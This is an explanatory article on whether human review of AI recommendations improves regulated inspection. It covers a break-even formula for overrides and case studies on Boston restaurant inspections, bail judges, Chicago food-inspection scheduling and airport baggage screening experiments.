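# Human review of AI recommendations in regulated inspection: when it adds safety and when it is a formality

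## What human review is for and how to tell whether it works

Regulated inspection is the checking of premises, products, passengers or records against legally binding rules. Examples include a health inspector checking a restaurant kitchen, a security officer working at an airport X-ray machine, and a quality reviewer going through the records of a drug batch before the factory may sell it. *Piloting digital solutions for risk‑based inspections in Italy*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes inspections, licensing and permitting as the pillars of regulatory delivery, which means making rules achieve their purpose.

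An inspector can miss a danger or act when there is none, for example by closing a clean kitchen, opening a harmless bag or destroying a good batch. There are also too few inspectors to check everything. Agencies and companies have therefore started to give them artificial intelligence (AI) systems to work from, and a person usually has to approve or reject a system's output before it takes effect. A *recommendation* is any such output, whether a ranking, an alarm, a score or a draft. The *reviewer* is the person with formal authority to accept or reject the recommendation, and an *override* is a decision by the reviewer that departs from it.

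### Three uses of AI in inspection

Some systems score or rank sites to help choose which to inspect. The reviewer is the manager or inspector who decides the week's visits before anyone has seen the premises. In the Italian province of Trento, a public agency pays farmers for practices such as mowing by hand or using little pesticide, but it has the staff to check only some of the claims. According to the OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery*, an algorithm that predicts the riskiest claims allowed the agency to revise its criteria for picking sites. The reviewer of such a list may have information that never reached the database, such as a neighbour's call yesterday about a smell or a restaurant's change of owner last week. She may also know how the old records were made, for instance that one district looks clean because its inspector seldom wrote anything down. But she will rarely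 find out whether she was right to skip a site, because nobody inspects it.

Other systems detect defects or threats while the inspection is under way. An airport system marks a region of an X-ray image, and Denmark's SAFE tool uses image and text recognition to search the internet for dangerous products on sale in 16 European countries. The reviewer of such a system sees the recommendation alongside the evidence and can often get more evidence by opening the bag, turning the component over, or taking a second measurement.

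Reviewers can catch more of a system's errors if they also see the cases it did not flag. In 2024 Israel's Corporations Authority introduced an automated process for the certificates of proper management that more than 23,000 non-profit organisations need each year. Supervisors can now concentrate on the cases that the system flags, and the OECD reports that the average response time fell from 45 days to one hour. A supervisor who sees only flagged cases can cancel a false alarm, but has little chance of finding a badly run non-profit that the system passed.

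The remaining use is drafting or checking documents, which usually comes after the inspection. Peru's water regulator, Sunass, has an application that generates inspection reports from the values inspectors enter in tables, and specialists then validate the reports. An inspector can compare a draft about her own visit with what she saw, but a specialist who was never on site can only compare it with the table. That comparison will expose an invented figure, but not a reading the inspector typed in wrongly.

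An old objection to human review is that organisations often install a system because they expect it to do better than the people who did the job before, then appoint those same people to oversee it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) calls this ironic and includes medical diagnosis among its examples. The objection is strong when the reviewer and the system use identical information, but much weaker when the reviewer can see something else, because a person who is worse than the system on average may still recognise some of its mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats review as a search for cues that something is wrong. Reviewers cannot notice cues that the screen hides or shows too briefly.

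The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions, and as a procedural formality otherwise. This definition makes the value of review measurable.

### How reviewers go wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice in place of one's own checking. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, stress that it can persist even when better, contradictory information is available. An inspector shows it when she notices grease around a kitchen's extractor fan but cuts the visit short because the system rated the place low-risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment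 with 2,784 participants, in which people annotating data with AI help were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Inspection systems also make correcting the AI harder than agreeing with it if approval takes one click and an override takes a written justification.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a screener lets through a bag with a knife in it because no alarm sounded. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a maintenance team replaces a good weld because the software marked it as cracked.

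Both are harder to avoid when prohibited items are rare. The *positive predictive value* of an alarm system is the share of its alarms that are correct, and it can be very low even when the system is good. Suppose that 100 bags in 100,000 contain a prohibited item, and that the system sounds an alarm for 90 of those 100 and for 5% of the harmless bags. It would produce 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, a positive predictive value of just under 2%. A screener who has opened fifty bags in a row and found nothing has some reason to doubt the next alarm, and her *compliance with alarms*, the share of alarms she acts on, may fall.

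People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see, which is called the *prevalence effect*. A screener who has looked at thousands of harmless bags is more likely to overlook a gun than one who sees guns every hour. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the trials, and 30% when they appeared in one in a hundred. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in airport baggage checks and cancer screening well below 1%. Someone reviewing a very accurate AI system is in a similar position, but the rare targets are the system's errors.

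### The break-even condition

For yes-or-no recommendations, we can count outcomes to work out how good a reviewer must be before her review helps. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sorts the outcomes into four groups, according to whether the recommendation was correct and whether the person followed it. The final decision is right when the person accepts a correct recommendation or overrides a wrong one.

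Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong. Let *c* be the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer reverses (the *error-catch rate*) and *w* the share of correct recommendations that she reverses (the *false-reversal rate*). Then:

final accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − w) + e·c

Without any review, accuracy would be 1 − e. Subtracting that leaves the change that review brings about:

change = e·c − (1 − e)·w

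The term e·c counts the errors that the reviewer removes, and (1 − e)·w counts the errors that she adds. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

c/w > (1 − e)/e

The ratio on the left measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. The threshold on the right depends only on the system and rises steeply as the system improves.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong (e) | c/w must exceed | Highest false-reversal rate at which a reviewer who catches 80% of errors breaks even |
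|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 5% | 19 | 4.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.8% |

At an error share of 1%, even a reviewer who catches every mistake will lower accuracy if she also reverses slightly more than 1% of the correct recommendations. A reviewer who overrides at random has c equal to w, a ratio of 1, and lowers accuracy whenever the system is right more than half the time. A *rubber stamp*, meaning review that approves nearly everything and has an error-catch rate close to zero, leaves accuracy almost unchanged. It takes up the reviewer's time and gives the false impression that somebody has checked the recommendations.

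The relevant error share is the share among the cases the reviewer sees. If a system errs in 1% of all cases but in 20% of those where it reports low confidence, a reviewer who handles only the latter needs a ratio of 4 rather than 99.

The formula also assumes that reversing a wrong answer produces the right one. This holds for yes-or-no questions but not for most documents, because a reviewer can replace a wrong sentence with another wrong one. If only a share *r* of her corrections are right, c·r replaces c in the formula, and the requirement becomes stricter.

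Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, and inspection cannot. The EDPS contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate payment, which annoys a customer, with a screening programme that fails to detect a breast cancer. Let *M* be the cost of a missed danger and *N* the cost of a needless action. Recommendations to pass and recommendations to act then need separate sums, each with its own e, c and w:

- For a recommendation to pass, a correct override prevents a missed danger and a wrong override causes a needless action. Review pays if c/w > (1 − e)/e × N/M.
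- For a recommendation to act, a correct override prevents a needless action and a wrong override lets a danger through. Review pays if c/w > (1 − e)/e × M/N.

Suppose a missed danger does as much harm as 20 needless actions. If 1% of passed items are dangerous, a reviewer does more good than harm only if she reverses wrong recommendations at more than about 5 times the rate at which she reverses correct ones. That threshold would be 99 if both errors were equally harmful. For alarms, if 20% are false, the threshold rises from 4 to 80. A reviewer who reverses half of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the correct ones has a ratio of 10. In 1,000 passed items, she finds five of the ten dangers, which prevents as much harm as 100 needless actions would do, and adds about 50 needless actions. In 1,000 alarms, she cancels 100 false ones but also 40 real ones, which does as much harm as 800 needless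 actions. An agency that weighs errors this way would do better to let her add inspections freely and make it harder for her to cancel them.

### Why the override rate says little

The override rate is a poor test of whether review is real, although organisations often have the figure because software logs it. A reviewer who makes decisions more accurate can have almost the same rate as one who makes them less accurate. Suppose a system makes 20,000 recommendations, of which 1,000 (5%) are wrong. One reviewer reverses 5% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the correct ones. That is 50 wrong and 950 correct, for an override rate of 5%, and accuracy falls from 95% to 90.5%. Another reviewer reverses 90% of the wrong recommendations and 0.5% of the correct ones. That is 900 wrong and 95 correct, which is also an override rate of about 5%, but accuracy rises to 99%.

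The gap widens when the AI is less accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues consider ten decisions in which the AI is right seven times and the person follows it seven times. The person gets all ten decisions right if the three overrides fall on the AI's three errors, but only four if they fall on correct recommendations.

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS remarks that such agreement may reflect trust in the tool but also raises the question of how independent the officers' judgement is. The agreement rate alone doesn't show this, because officers could reach 95% either by approving nearly everything without looking or by examining every case carefully and finding the system mostly right.

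A high override rate isn't reassuring either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars, none of them professionals, to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. The AI advice they saw was right in exactly 75% of cases. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of cases, reversing correct advice in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%. Their error-catch rate was therefore about 39% and their false-reversal rate about 28%, a ratio of 1.4, when they needed a ratio of 3 to break even. They were right about 64% of the time, less than the 75% they would have achieved by accepting all the advice. Amateurs judging car prices online are very different from trained inspectors, but the result is consistent with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

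A rise in accuracy doesn't always mean that people are catching more of the system's mistakes. Mishra and colleagues also varied how much of the system's reasoning participants saw. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the barest display to 66.9% with the fullest, but the share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. They had become more willing to agree with a system that was usually right, but no better at spotting its mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, which would exclude this kind of gain.

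Judging a reviewer therefore requires both rates, c and w, and measuring them requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Ordinary inspection records don't show this. When the system passes a restaurant and the reviewer agrees, no one visits, so a shared mistake goes unnoticed until customers fall ill. An agency can inspect a random sample of the passed sites. It can also use a *seeded test*, a case with a known answer placed in the normal work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Either way, there are few errors to count when the system is good. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a random sample of a thousand contains about ten errors, and a reviewer who catches eight of ten could have a true error-catch rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%.

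## Restaurant inspections in Boston: overrides that did not improve decisions

Boston's Inspectional Services Department aims to inspect every restaurant at least twice a year, but in the mid-2010s its 20 to 30 inspectors had time to reach only 40% of them. In early 2016 the city tried giving inspectors lists that mixed their own choices with those of two algorithms, and left them free to decide where to go. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, found that the algorithms predicted violations better than the inspectors did, but that inspectors often overrode them, partly to serve the department's other aims. They also found that the overrides did not substantially advance those aims overall. A January 2022 draft of the paper, by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, gives the detailed figures.

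### The pilot

Before the pilot, each inspector decided during the day which restaurants in her ward to visit. The head inspector wanted her to start with those that posed the greatest risk to public health and, secondarily, to keep her visits close together. She also had her own reason to find the worst kitchens early, because each complaint about a restaurant added to her workload by requiring an inspection within a set time.

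Inspectors gave 1 point for a minor violation such as standing water, 2 for a critical violation such as fruit flies, and 5 for a direct risk of food-borne illness such as poor refrigeration. Restaurants' scores ranged from 0 to 60 between 2007 and 2015.

The pilot ran from 1 February to 25 March 2016, in four periods of about two weeks. Each period began with the same steps:

1. Each inspector ranked restaurants in her ward in the order in which she intended to inspect them, usually naming 15 to 21.
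2. A simple algorithm ranked the ward's restaurants by their average number of violations in past inspections.
3. A more complex algorithm ranked them using past inspections and data from the review site Yelp, including how often reviewers used words such as "unclean". It was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The city had obtained it through a public contest that more than 700 people entered.
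4. The city's data team took the top restaurants from each ranking in equal numbers, removed duplicates and shuffled the rest into a single list.

Inspectors ranked restaurants before they saw the list, so the researchers knew where inspectors would have gone without it. Because the list was shuffled, a restaurant's place on it didn't depend on who had picked it. The city asked inspectors to work down the list in order but didn't require it, so the list was a recommendation. An inspector who skipped a restaurant to visit one further down was overriding it.

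The lists named 1,042 restaurants, far more than the 361 that inspectors visited. For the last two periods the city filled the lists with restaurants left over from earlier periods, which upset the equal shares. Glaeser and colleagues therefore concentrated on the 674 restaurants that at least one of the three rankings had placed in its top 20. Inspectors visited 280 of these. They couldn't have visited them all, so a skipped restaurant is not in itself evidence that an inspector disagreed with the list. Disagreement has to be inferred from which restaurants inspectors skipped most.

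### Better predictions, fewer visits

| Which ranking placed the restaurant in its top 20 | Restaurants | Share that inspectors visited | Average violation points at those visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspector's own, alone | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Past violations, alone | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Random forest with Yelp data, alone | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Two or all three rankings | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

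Restaurants that only an algorithm had picked scored about 5 points more than those that only an inspector had picked, the equivalent of one additional risk of food-borne illness per restaurant. The study reports this advantage as over 50%, though the exact figure depends on how one counts restaurants that appeared in several rankings. An earlier draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), counted such restaurants once for each ranking and put the advantage at 4 to 4.5 points on a base of 8.2.

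In the pilot, the random forest that used Yelp data differed by only 0.15 points from the simple average of past violations. But the pilot was small, and the confidence interval for that difference runs from about −3.8 to +4.1 points, so either algorithm could be considerably better. The safer conclusion is that a city could have gotten most of the improvement from records it already had.

Inspectors were about half as likely to visit a restaurant that only an algorithm had picked as one that only they had picked. They were no more likely to visit restaurants that several rankings agreed on, although these had the most violations. Almost every inspector showed the same preference, so the average isn't due to a few individuals.

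### Did the overrides serve other aims?

An inspector who finds fewer violations may still be making good decisions, for example by saving travel time or visiting restaurants that nobody has inspected for a year. The city had also asked inspectors to rank restaurants in the order they intended to visit them, which can differ from the order of expected violations. Glaeser and colleagues tested four other aims that might have justified the overrides.

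When city staff later asked inspectors why they overrode the list, they most often cited travel. They said the list ignored distance, and that they had tried to visit the closest restaurants while giving priority to those they thought most likely to have violations. The researchers compared the distance to each inspector's next restaurant with the distance to the nearest algorithm-picked restaurant she had not visited, and found that the unvisited one was often closer. An agency that requires written reasons for overrides could collect many sincere explanations that are inconsistent with its own records.

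Overdue visits explained little of the inspectors' choices. Restaurants picked only by inspectors had gone an average of 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 for the past-violations ranking and 153 for the random forest. That difference favours the inspectors but is small enough to be due to chance. The restaurants they visited had waited 181 days, compared with 172 for those they skipped.

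Inspectors also did not concentrate on the most serious violations. The restaurants the algorithms picked had slightly more violations at all three levels of severity. Judging by the number of Yelp reviews, inspectors were no more likely than the algorithms to pick popular restaurants, where poor hygiene could make more people ill.

With only 280 visits, these tests could have missed modest benefits, and several small ones might add up. The published article allows for this, saying that inspectors overrode the algorithms partly with other aims in mind. But for travel, the aim inspectors themselves cited, the evidence suggests a loss rather than a benefit. The four tests did not cover the aim of treating different kinds of restaurant fairly. The 2019 draft reports that about 54% of the algorithms' picks served what it calls ethnic cuisine, compared with 32% of the inspectors' picks, and that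 some inspection departments are sensitive to such targeting. An inspector who skipped some of these restaurants to spread her visits more evenly would appear in the results to be bad at finding violations.

### Why inspectors kept to their own choices

Algorithm aversion is unlikely to explain the overrides in Boston, because the city never told inspectors that an algorithm was involved. The term refers to how people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer their own forecasts, even if the algorithm is more accurate overall. The city presented the lists as a "new way of doing inspections" and explained that the data team had added restaurants that seemed more likely to have violations. Inspectors reportedly welcomed the idea of using data.

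This doesn't rule out a more general preference for one's own opinion over anyone else's advice. An inspector who had just submitted fifteen names could easily tell which restaurants on the list were her own picks. Favouritism towards particular owners seems less likely, since the department moved inspectors to a new ward every two years and they often visited a restaurant less than twice a year.

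Glaeser and colleagues think inspectors were probably following rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, older businesses and cheaper ones. The records loosely fit this explanation. Chains made up 10% of the restaurants that only inspectors had picked, 4% of those that only the past-violations ranking had picked, and none of those that only the random forest had picked. Inspectors also favoured older businesses. Most of the other differences were small, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. If they are right, inspectors made many of the overrides to find violations, not to gain some other benefit, but predicted violations less accurately than the algorithms did.

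Inspectors have similar freedom elsewhere. Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 departments in the United States, and all of them gave inspectors considerable authority over which premises to visit. Of the 29 departments covered in the 2022 draft, about three-quarters were behind on their inspection targets, and over 70% rated the importance of inspectors' discretion at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. One manager pointed out that software might not account for restaurants near a baseball stadium becoming busier, and more likely to neglect hygiene, when the season starts.

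But inspectors can use this kind of knowledge to correct a recommendation only if they look at the recommendation, and many did not. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used them and only four used them weekly. Boston continued to explore targeting for a few years after the pilot, then returned to a system that used only complaints about specific incidents and the required number of inspections.

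### The restaurants that nobody visited

The pilot's main weakness is that nobody knows what inspectors would have found in the restaurants they skipped. Without those results, we can't calculate the inspectors' error-catch and false-reversal rates or check them against the break-even condition.

If an inspector skipped the recommended restaurants that she knew had recently hired a competent manager, her overrides would be sensible. The algorithms would also look better than they were, because she would visit only the worst of their picks. Glaeser and colleagues checked for such selection and found that inspectors had not favoured restaurants near the top of the algorithms' rankings. This is a weak test, because a restaurant's position within the top 20 did not predict how many violations it had. An inspector who used her own knowledge to choose the dirtiest kitchens would not necessarily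 have chosen the highest-ranked ones.

Inspectors visited 109 of the 381 restaurants that at least one algorithm had placed in its top 20, and found an average of about 13 violation points. At the 171 restaurants that they had picked and no algorithm had, they found an average of 6.8. If the 272 algorithm picks they skipped were as bad as the 109 they visited, the table's figures imply that spending all 280 visits on the algorithms' picks would have uncovered about 40% more violation points. The overrides would not have reduced the total only if the skipped picks averaged no more than 6.8 points, about half the average of those that inspectors visited.

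Inspectors would have needed considerable skill to sort the algorithms' picks that well, and their own first choices show little sign of it. According to the paper, selection is also unlikely to reverse the result, though it could change the size of the gain. The city would have learned much more by inspecting a few dozen of the skipped restaurants, chosen at random.

### Bail judges: most did worse, a few did better

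The Boston averages cannot show whether some inspectors were good at overriding. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) had enough data to examine this for individual bail judges, who decide whether a defendant goes free while awaiting trial. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining, overriding it in 18% of cases overall.

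By law, these judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. This makes their decisions easier to assess than an inspector's. But the records have a gap like the one in Boston, because they don't show whether a jailed defendant would have missed court or committed a crime if released.

A simple comparison of misconduct rates would also be unfair to lenient judges, who release more risky people because they release more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. The effect of her discretion is

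Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

where M is the share of released defendants who go on to commit misconduct. A positive Δ means that she did worse than the algorithm. A judge who disagrees with the algorithm only about how many people to release has a Δ of zero.

M(judge) is in the court records. M(algorithm) is not, because judges had detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. The researchers estimated it as follows:

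1. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random among those on the same shift. After an adjustment for shifts, every judge faced similar defendants.
2. For all defendants below a given risk score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she had released.
3. They drew a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Its height there estimates how much misconduct would follow if judges released everyone below that score, which is exactly what the algorithm would do with its cut-off at that score.
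4. They repeated this for other cut-offs, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate that the judges had used.

The extension in step 3 is an assumption, but a modest one here, since many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The share of judges who did worse ranged from 87% to 98% across different versions of the extrapolation. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% and 10% figures in the article later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

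They also estimated that 69% of judges did worse than chance. Releasing defendants by lottery would free a group with the same average risk as all defendants, estimated at 14.7%, while the rate among the people judges actually released was 15.9%. The 69% estimate is much less certain than the comparison with the algorithm, ranging from 41% to 92% across different versions of the extrapolation. It fell to 8% when the researchers counted only releases that did not depend on paying money bail, though nearly all judges still did worse than the algorithm. Some judges may have been poor at guessing who could afford bail, which is a different mistake from misjudging who is dangerous.

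The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and, as far as the recorded characteristics show, for similar defendants. They had similar years of experience but were less likely to be former police officers. Angelova and colleagues think that the better judges made good use of information that the algorithm lacked, such as a defence lawyer's account of a defendant's ties to the community. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain unrelated defendants with low risk scores.

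The better judges generally produced smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk, while the weaker judges produced larger ones, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, so a court could use past performance to decide whose overrides to trust.

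Boston could not have applied this method to its pilot. Each inspector made about 20 visits, while every judge in the bail study had at least 100 cases. The department also gives each inspector her own ward, so a difference between two inspectors could reflect differences between their neighbourhoods. To use the method, an inspection agency would have to send inspectors to premises more or less at random.

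### Chicago: a reason to override the whole schedule

A bail judge's only legal task is to predict misconduct, but inspection agencies have more to consider, including whether all parts of a city get similar protection. Data scientists working for Chicago built a model to help schedule routine visits by its health department, which oversees more than 16,000 food businesses. They tested it by reordering two months of past inspections so that the riskiest came first, and found that inspectors would have discovered critical violations a week earlier on average.

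*Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) examined who would benefit. One of the model's inputs was the inspector who would make the visit. To protect inspectors' identities, the city had sorted them into six groups by how often they cited critical violations, from 2.5% of inspections in the most lenient group to 41% in the strictest. The researchers looked at restaurants that inspectors from different groups had visited and confirmed that the gap came from the inspectors, not the restaurants.

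The model learned that strict inspectors tend to find critical violations, so it scheduled their visits earlier. Because each inspector works in a limited part of the city, this shifted inspections earlier or later for entire districts. In simulations over 16 periods of 60 days, inspectors found critical violations sooner than the citywide average in four of Chicago's nine regions and later in the other five, with a delay of at least 10 days in two of them. Under the schedule inspectors actually followed, all nine regions were close to the average.

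Boston's algorithms have a milder form of this weakness. A restaurant's past violations partly reflect how strict its past inspectors were, as the Boston researchers acknowledge. But Boston ranked restaurants separately within each ward, so a strict inspector in one ward could not draw visits away from other wards.

Chicago's model is a good reason for an agency to keep the power to override, but not necessarily to give it to individual inspectors. An inspector who sees only her own list cannot know that restaurants in another part of the city are waiting longer because a colleague there is lenient. A manager who sees the full schedule could notice this and change it. She could also change how the city uses the model. Singh and colleagues tried four ways of retraining it, which reduced the regional gaps without removing them. Two simpler changes worked better. One hid the inspector's group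 from the model when it made predictions, and the other used the model only to reorder each inspector's own visits.

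## Airport baggage screening: how screeners respond to machine alarms

Researchers who study airport screening make the test images themselves, so they know which bags contain a bomb and can measure how often screeners reverse wrong alarms and how often they reverse correct ones. Boston could not make the same comparison for its restaurant inspections, because it never learned what inspectors would have found in the restaurants they skipped. A Swiss group that includes David Huegli and Adrian Schwaninger ran the main airport experiments. Schwaninger also chairs the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA) in Zurich, which does research and supplies training software to airports.

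### From the X-ray image to the bag search

At the checkpoint, a screener checks an X-ray image of each cabin bag for guns, knives and bombs. Many airports give her at most 15 seconds per image. If she thinks the bag may contain something prohibited, she sends it to secondary search, where a colleague tests it for traces of explosive or opens it.

Many X-ray machines also have an explosives detection system, which draws a red frame around any area of the image that might show explosive material. According to Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, modern systems that show a bag from several angles detect 75–90% of explosives and give false alarms on 6–20% of other bags.

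Airports handle these alarms in one of two ways. Under on-screen clearing, the screener examines the framed area, and if she thinks the alarm is wrong, she clears it and the passenger walks on. Under automatic referral, every bag with an alarm goes to secondary search, whatever she thinks. In both cases she still has to search the image, because the system misses some bombs and does not look for guns or knives.

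Most countries use automatic referral, which sends every bag that triggers an alarm to secondary search, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021). The others let screeners clear alarms, mainly to keep the queue moving. With a false alarm rate of 20%, automatic referral would send one in five harmless bags to secondary search, which CASRA considers impractical. Computer simulations suggest that a checkpoint could do secondary searches on about 5% of bags without extra staff.

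### When most alarms are false

The positive predictive value is especially low for bombs, which are far rarer than other prohibited items. Huegli and colleagues (2025) simulated a system with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%. If 1 bag in 10,000 held a bomb, this system would flag 75 of the 100 bags with bombs in a million, along with about 70,000 harmless bags. Only about 1 alarm in 900 would be true, and the share would be even smaller at a real airport, where surely far fewer than 1 bag in 10,000 holds a bomb.

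Airports insert fictional threats into the images screeners see and carry out covert tests. CASRA estimates that, as a result, simulated explosives appear in 1–2% of images. If the system detected these as reliably as real bombs, 10–18% of its alarms would mark a real or simulated explosive.

Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, examined how such odds affect screeners. They gave 122 professionals a simulated screening task with one of three alarm systems. The first resembled the machines then in use. The second was the same system switched on for only a quarter of the bags, as an airport might do if it chose bags by passenger and flight risk. The third had a stricter threshold, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more explosives.

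| Simulated system | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that screeners acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical machine | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Typical machine, on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |

One of the first two systems raised false alarms four times as often as the other, but screeners acted on nearly the same share of alarms from each. The last two had the same false alarm rate, but screeners acted on far more alarms from the one whose alarms were more often true. This suggests that false-alarm fatigue, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, depends less on the number of false alarms a person sees than on the proportion of alarms that are false. Switching a system off for some bags would spare screeners many false alarms but give them no more reason to believe the remaining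 alarms.

The compliance rate, like the override rate, doesn't show which alarms a screener acted on. If 30% of alarms are true and she acts on 28%, she may still have dismissed many of the true ones. With the typical machine, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, and screeners and machine together found fewer of these explosives than the machine marked on its own. Bare explosives lack the battery, detonator and wires of a complete bomb, which a passenger could add after the checkpoint. On an X-ray, the explosives often look like a harmless lump of organic material.

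Screeners did much better with complete bombs, whose parts they learn to recognise in training. They found 79–88% of these with all three systems, even the one that marked only 21% of explosives. They also acted more often on true alarms than on false ones, so they weren't ignoring alarms at random. Screeners using the typical machine cleared so many of its false alarms that they sent about as many harmless bags to secondary search as the groups whose machines had a quarter of its false alarm rate. On-screen clearing therefore worked well for limiting queues, but it failed on the alarms that screeners could not check by eye, where they most need the machine's help.

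### Bombs inside electronic devices

European rules let passengers leave laptops in their bags if the airport uses one of the better explosives detection systems. This saves time but clutters the image, and a laptop's casing can hide the parts of a bomb. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 professional screeners, and analysed results from 98, on images in which every bomb, gun and knife was inside an electronic device. Half of these devices were laptops, and the rest were objects such as speakerphones and kettles.

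One group saw the devices in separate trays without explosives detection. A second group saw them in trays with explosives detection, and a third saw them inside bags with explosives detection. The simulated system marked 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 of the 336 harmless images, so about a quarter of its alarms were correct.

| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms that screeners cleared | 42% | 54% |
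| False alarms that screeners cleared | 87% | 92% |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| *Calculated from these results:* | | |
| Bombs found with on-screen clearing | about 54% | about 39% |
| Bombs found with automatic referral | about 85% | about 80% |
| Harmless images sent to search with on-screen clearing | about 9% | about 4% |
| Harmless images sent to search with automatic referral | about 18% | about 13% |

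The calculated rows for automatic referral assume that secondary search would find every bomb that reached it and screeners would search unmarked bags as carefully as before. Both assumptions may be somewhat optimistic, but the difference is large. The machine alone marked 75% of the bombs, and letting screeners clear its alarms cut detection to about half that rate when the devices were inside bags.

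Clearing an alarm counts as an override. Screeners looking at bags cleared 92% of false alarms (the error-catch rate) and 54% of true ones (the false-reversal rate), so they could tell the two apart to some extent. Because most alarms in the experiment were false, the screeners would have raised the share of alarms handled correctly. That would be an improvement only if searching a harmless bag were as bad as missing a bomb.

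Huegli and colleagues attribute the unmarked bombs that screeners missed to over-reliance on the machine. They point out that screeners have good reason to relax when there is no alarm, because there is usually no bomb, but that this leads to omission errors. Over-reliance may not be the whole explanation. Screeners without explosives detection found fewer bombs in trays than screeners who had it, so the unaided group must have missed roughly half or more with no machine to rely on. There was no unaided group for comparison on bombs inside bags, and some of the 82% may reflect how hard these bombs were to see.

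The alarms did not appear to harm the search for guns and knives. But in this experiment the system never put a red frame on an image that contained a gun or a knife, so the experiment could not test whether a frame would draw attention away from the weapon.

### Alarms in the wrong place

In a 2025 experiment, Huegli and colleagues tested whether alarms in the wrong place make screeners miss a real threat elsewhere in the image. They call such an alarm a miscue. For example, an explosives detection system may mark a block of cheese in one corner of a bag when there is a knife in another.

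The study tested 112 certified screeners from one international airport during working hours, and analysed 99 after excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who had not completed all the trials. Each screener practised on 66 images with feedback, then judged 534 more without feedback. About a quarter of the test images contained a threat (64 had bombs, 32 had guns and 32 had knives). To report a threat, screeners had to click on it.

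The system marked 48 of the 64 bombs and gave 32 wrong alarms in every group, but the researchers varied where the wrong alarms fell:

- In the false-alarm group, all 32 were on harmless bags.
- In the miscue group, all 32 were on bags that contained a gun or a knife, so half of those bags had an alarm in the wrong place.
- In the mixed group, 16 were on harmless bags and 16 on bags with a gun or a knife.

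The researchers told screeners how reliable the system was overall, but not which kind of wrong alarm to expect.

The kind of machine error made no detectable difference to how well screeners found bombs. The hit rates were 93% in the false-alarm group, 92% in the miscue group and 90% in the mixed group. The machine marked only 75% of the bombs, so even if screeners had accepted every true alarm, they would have needed to find at least 60% of the unmarked bombs to reach 90%. These were ordinary bombs in ordinary bags, which trained screeners recognise well, unlike the bombs hidden in electronics.

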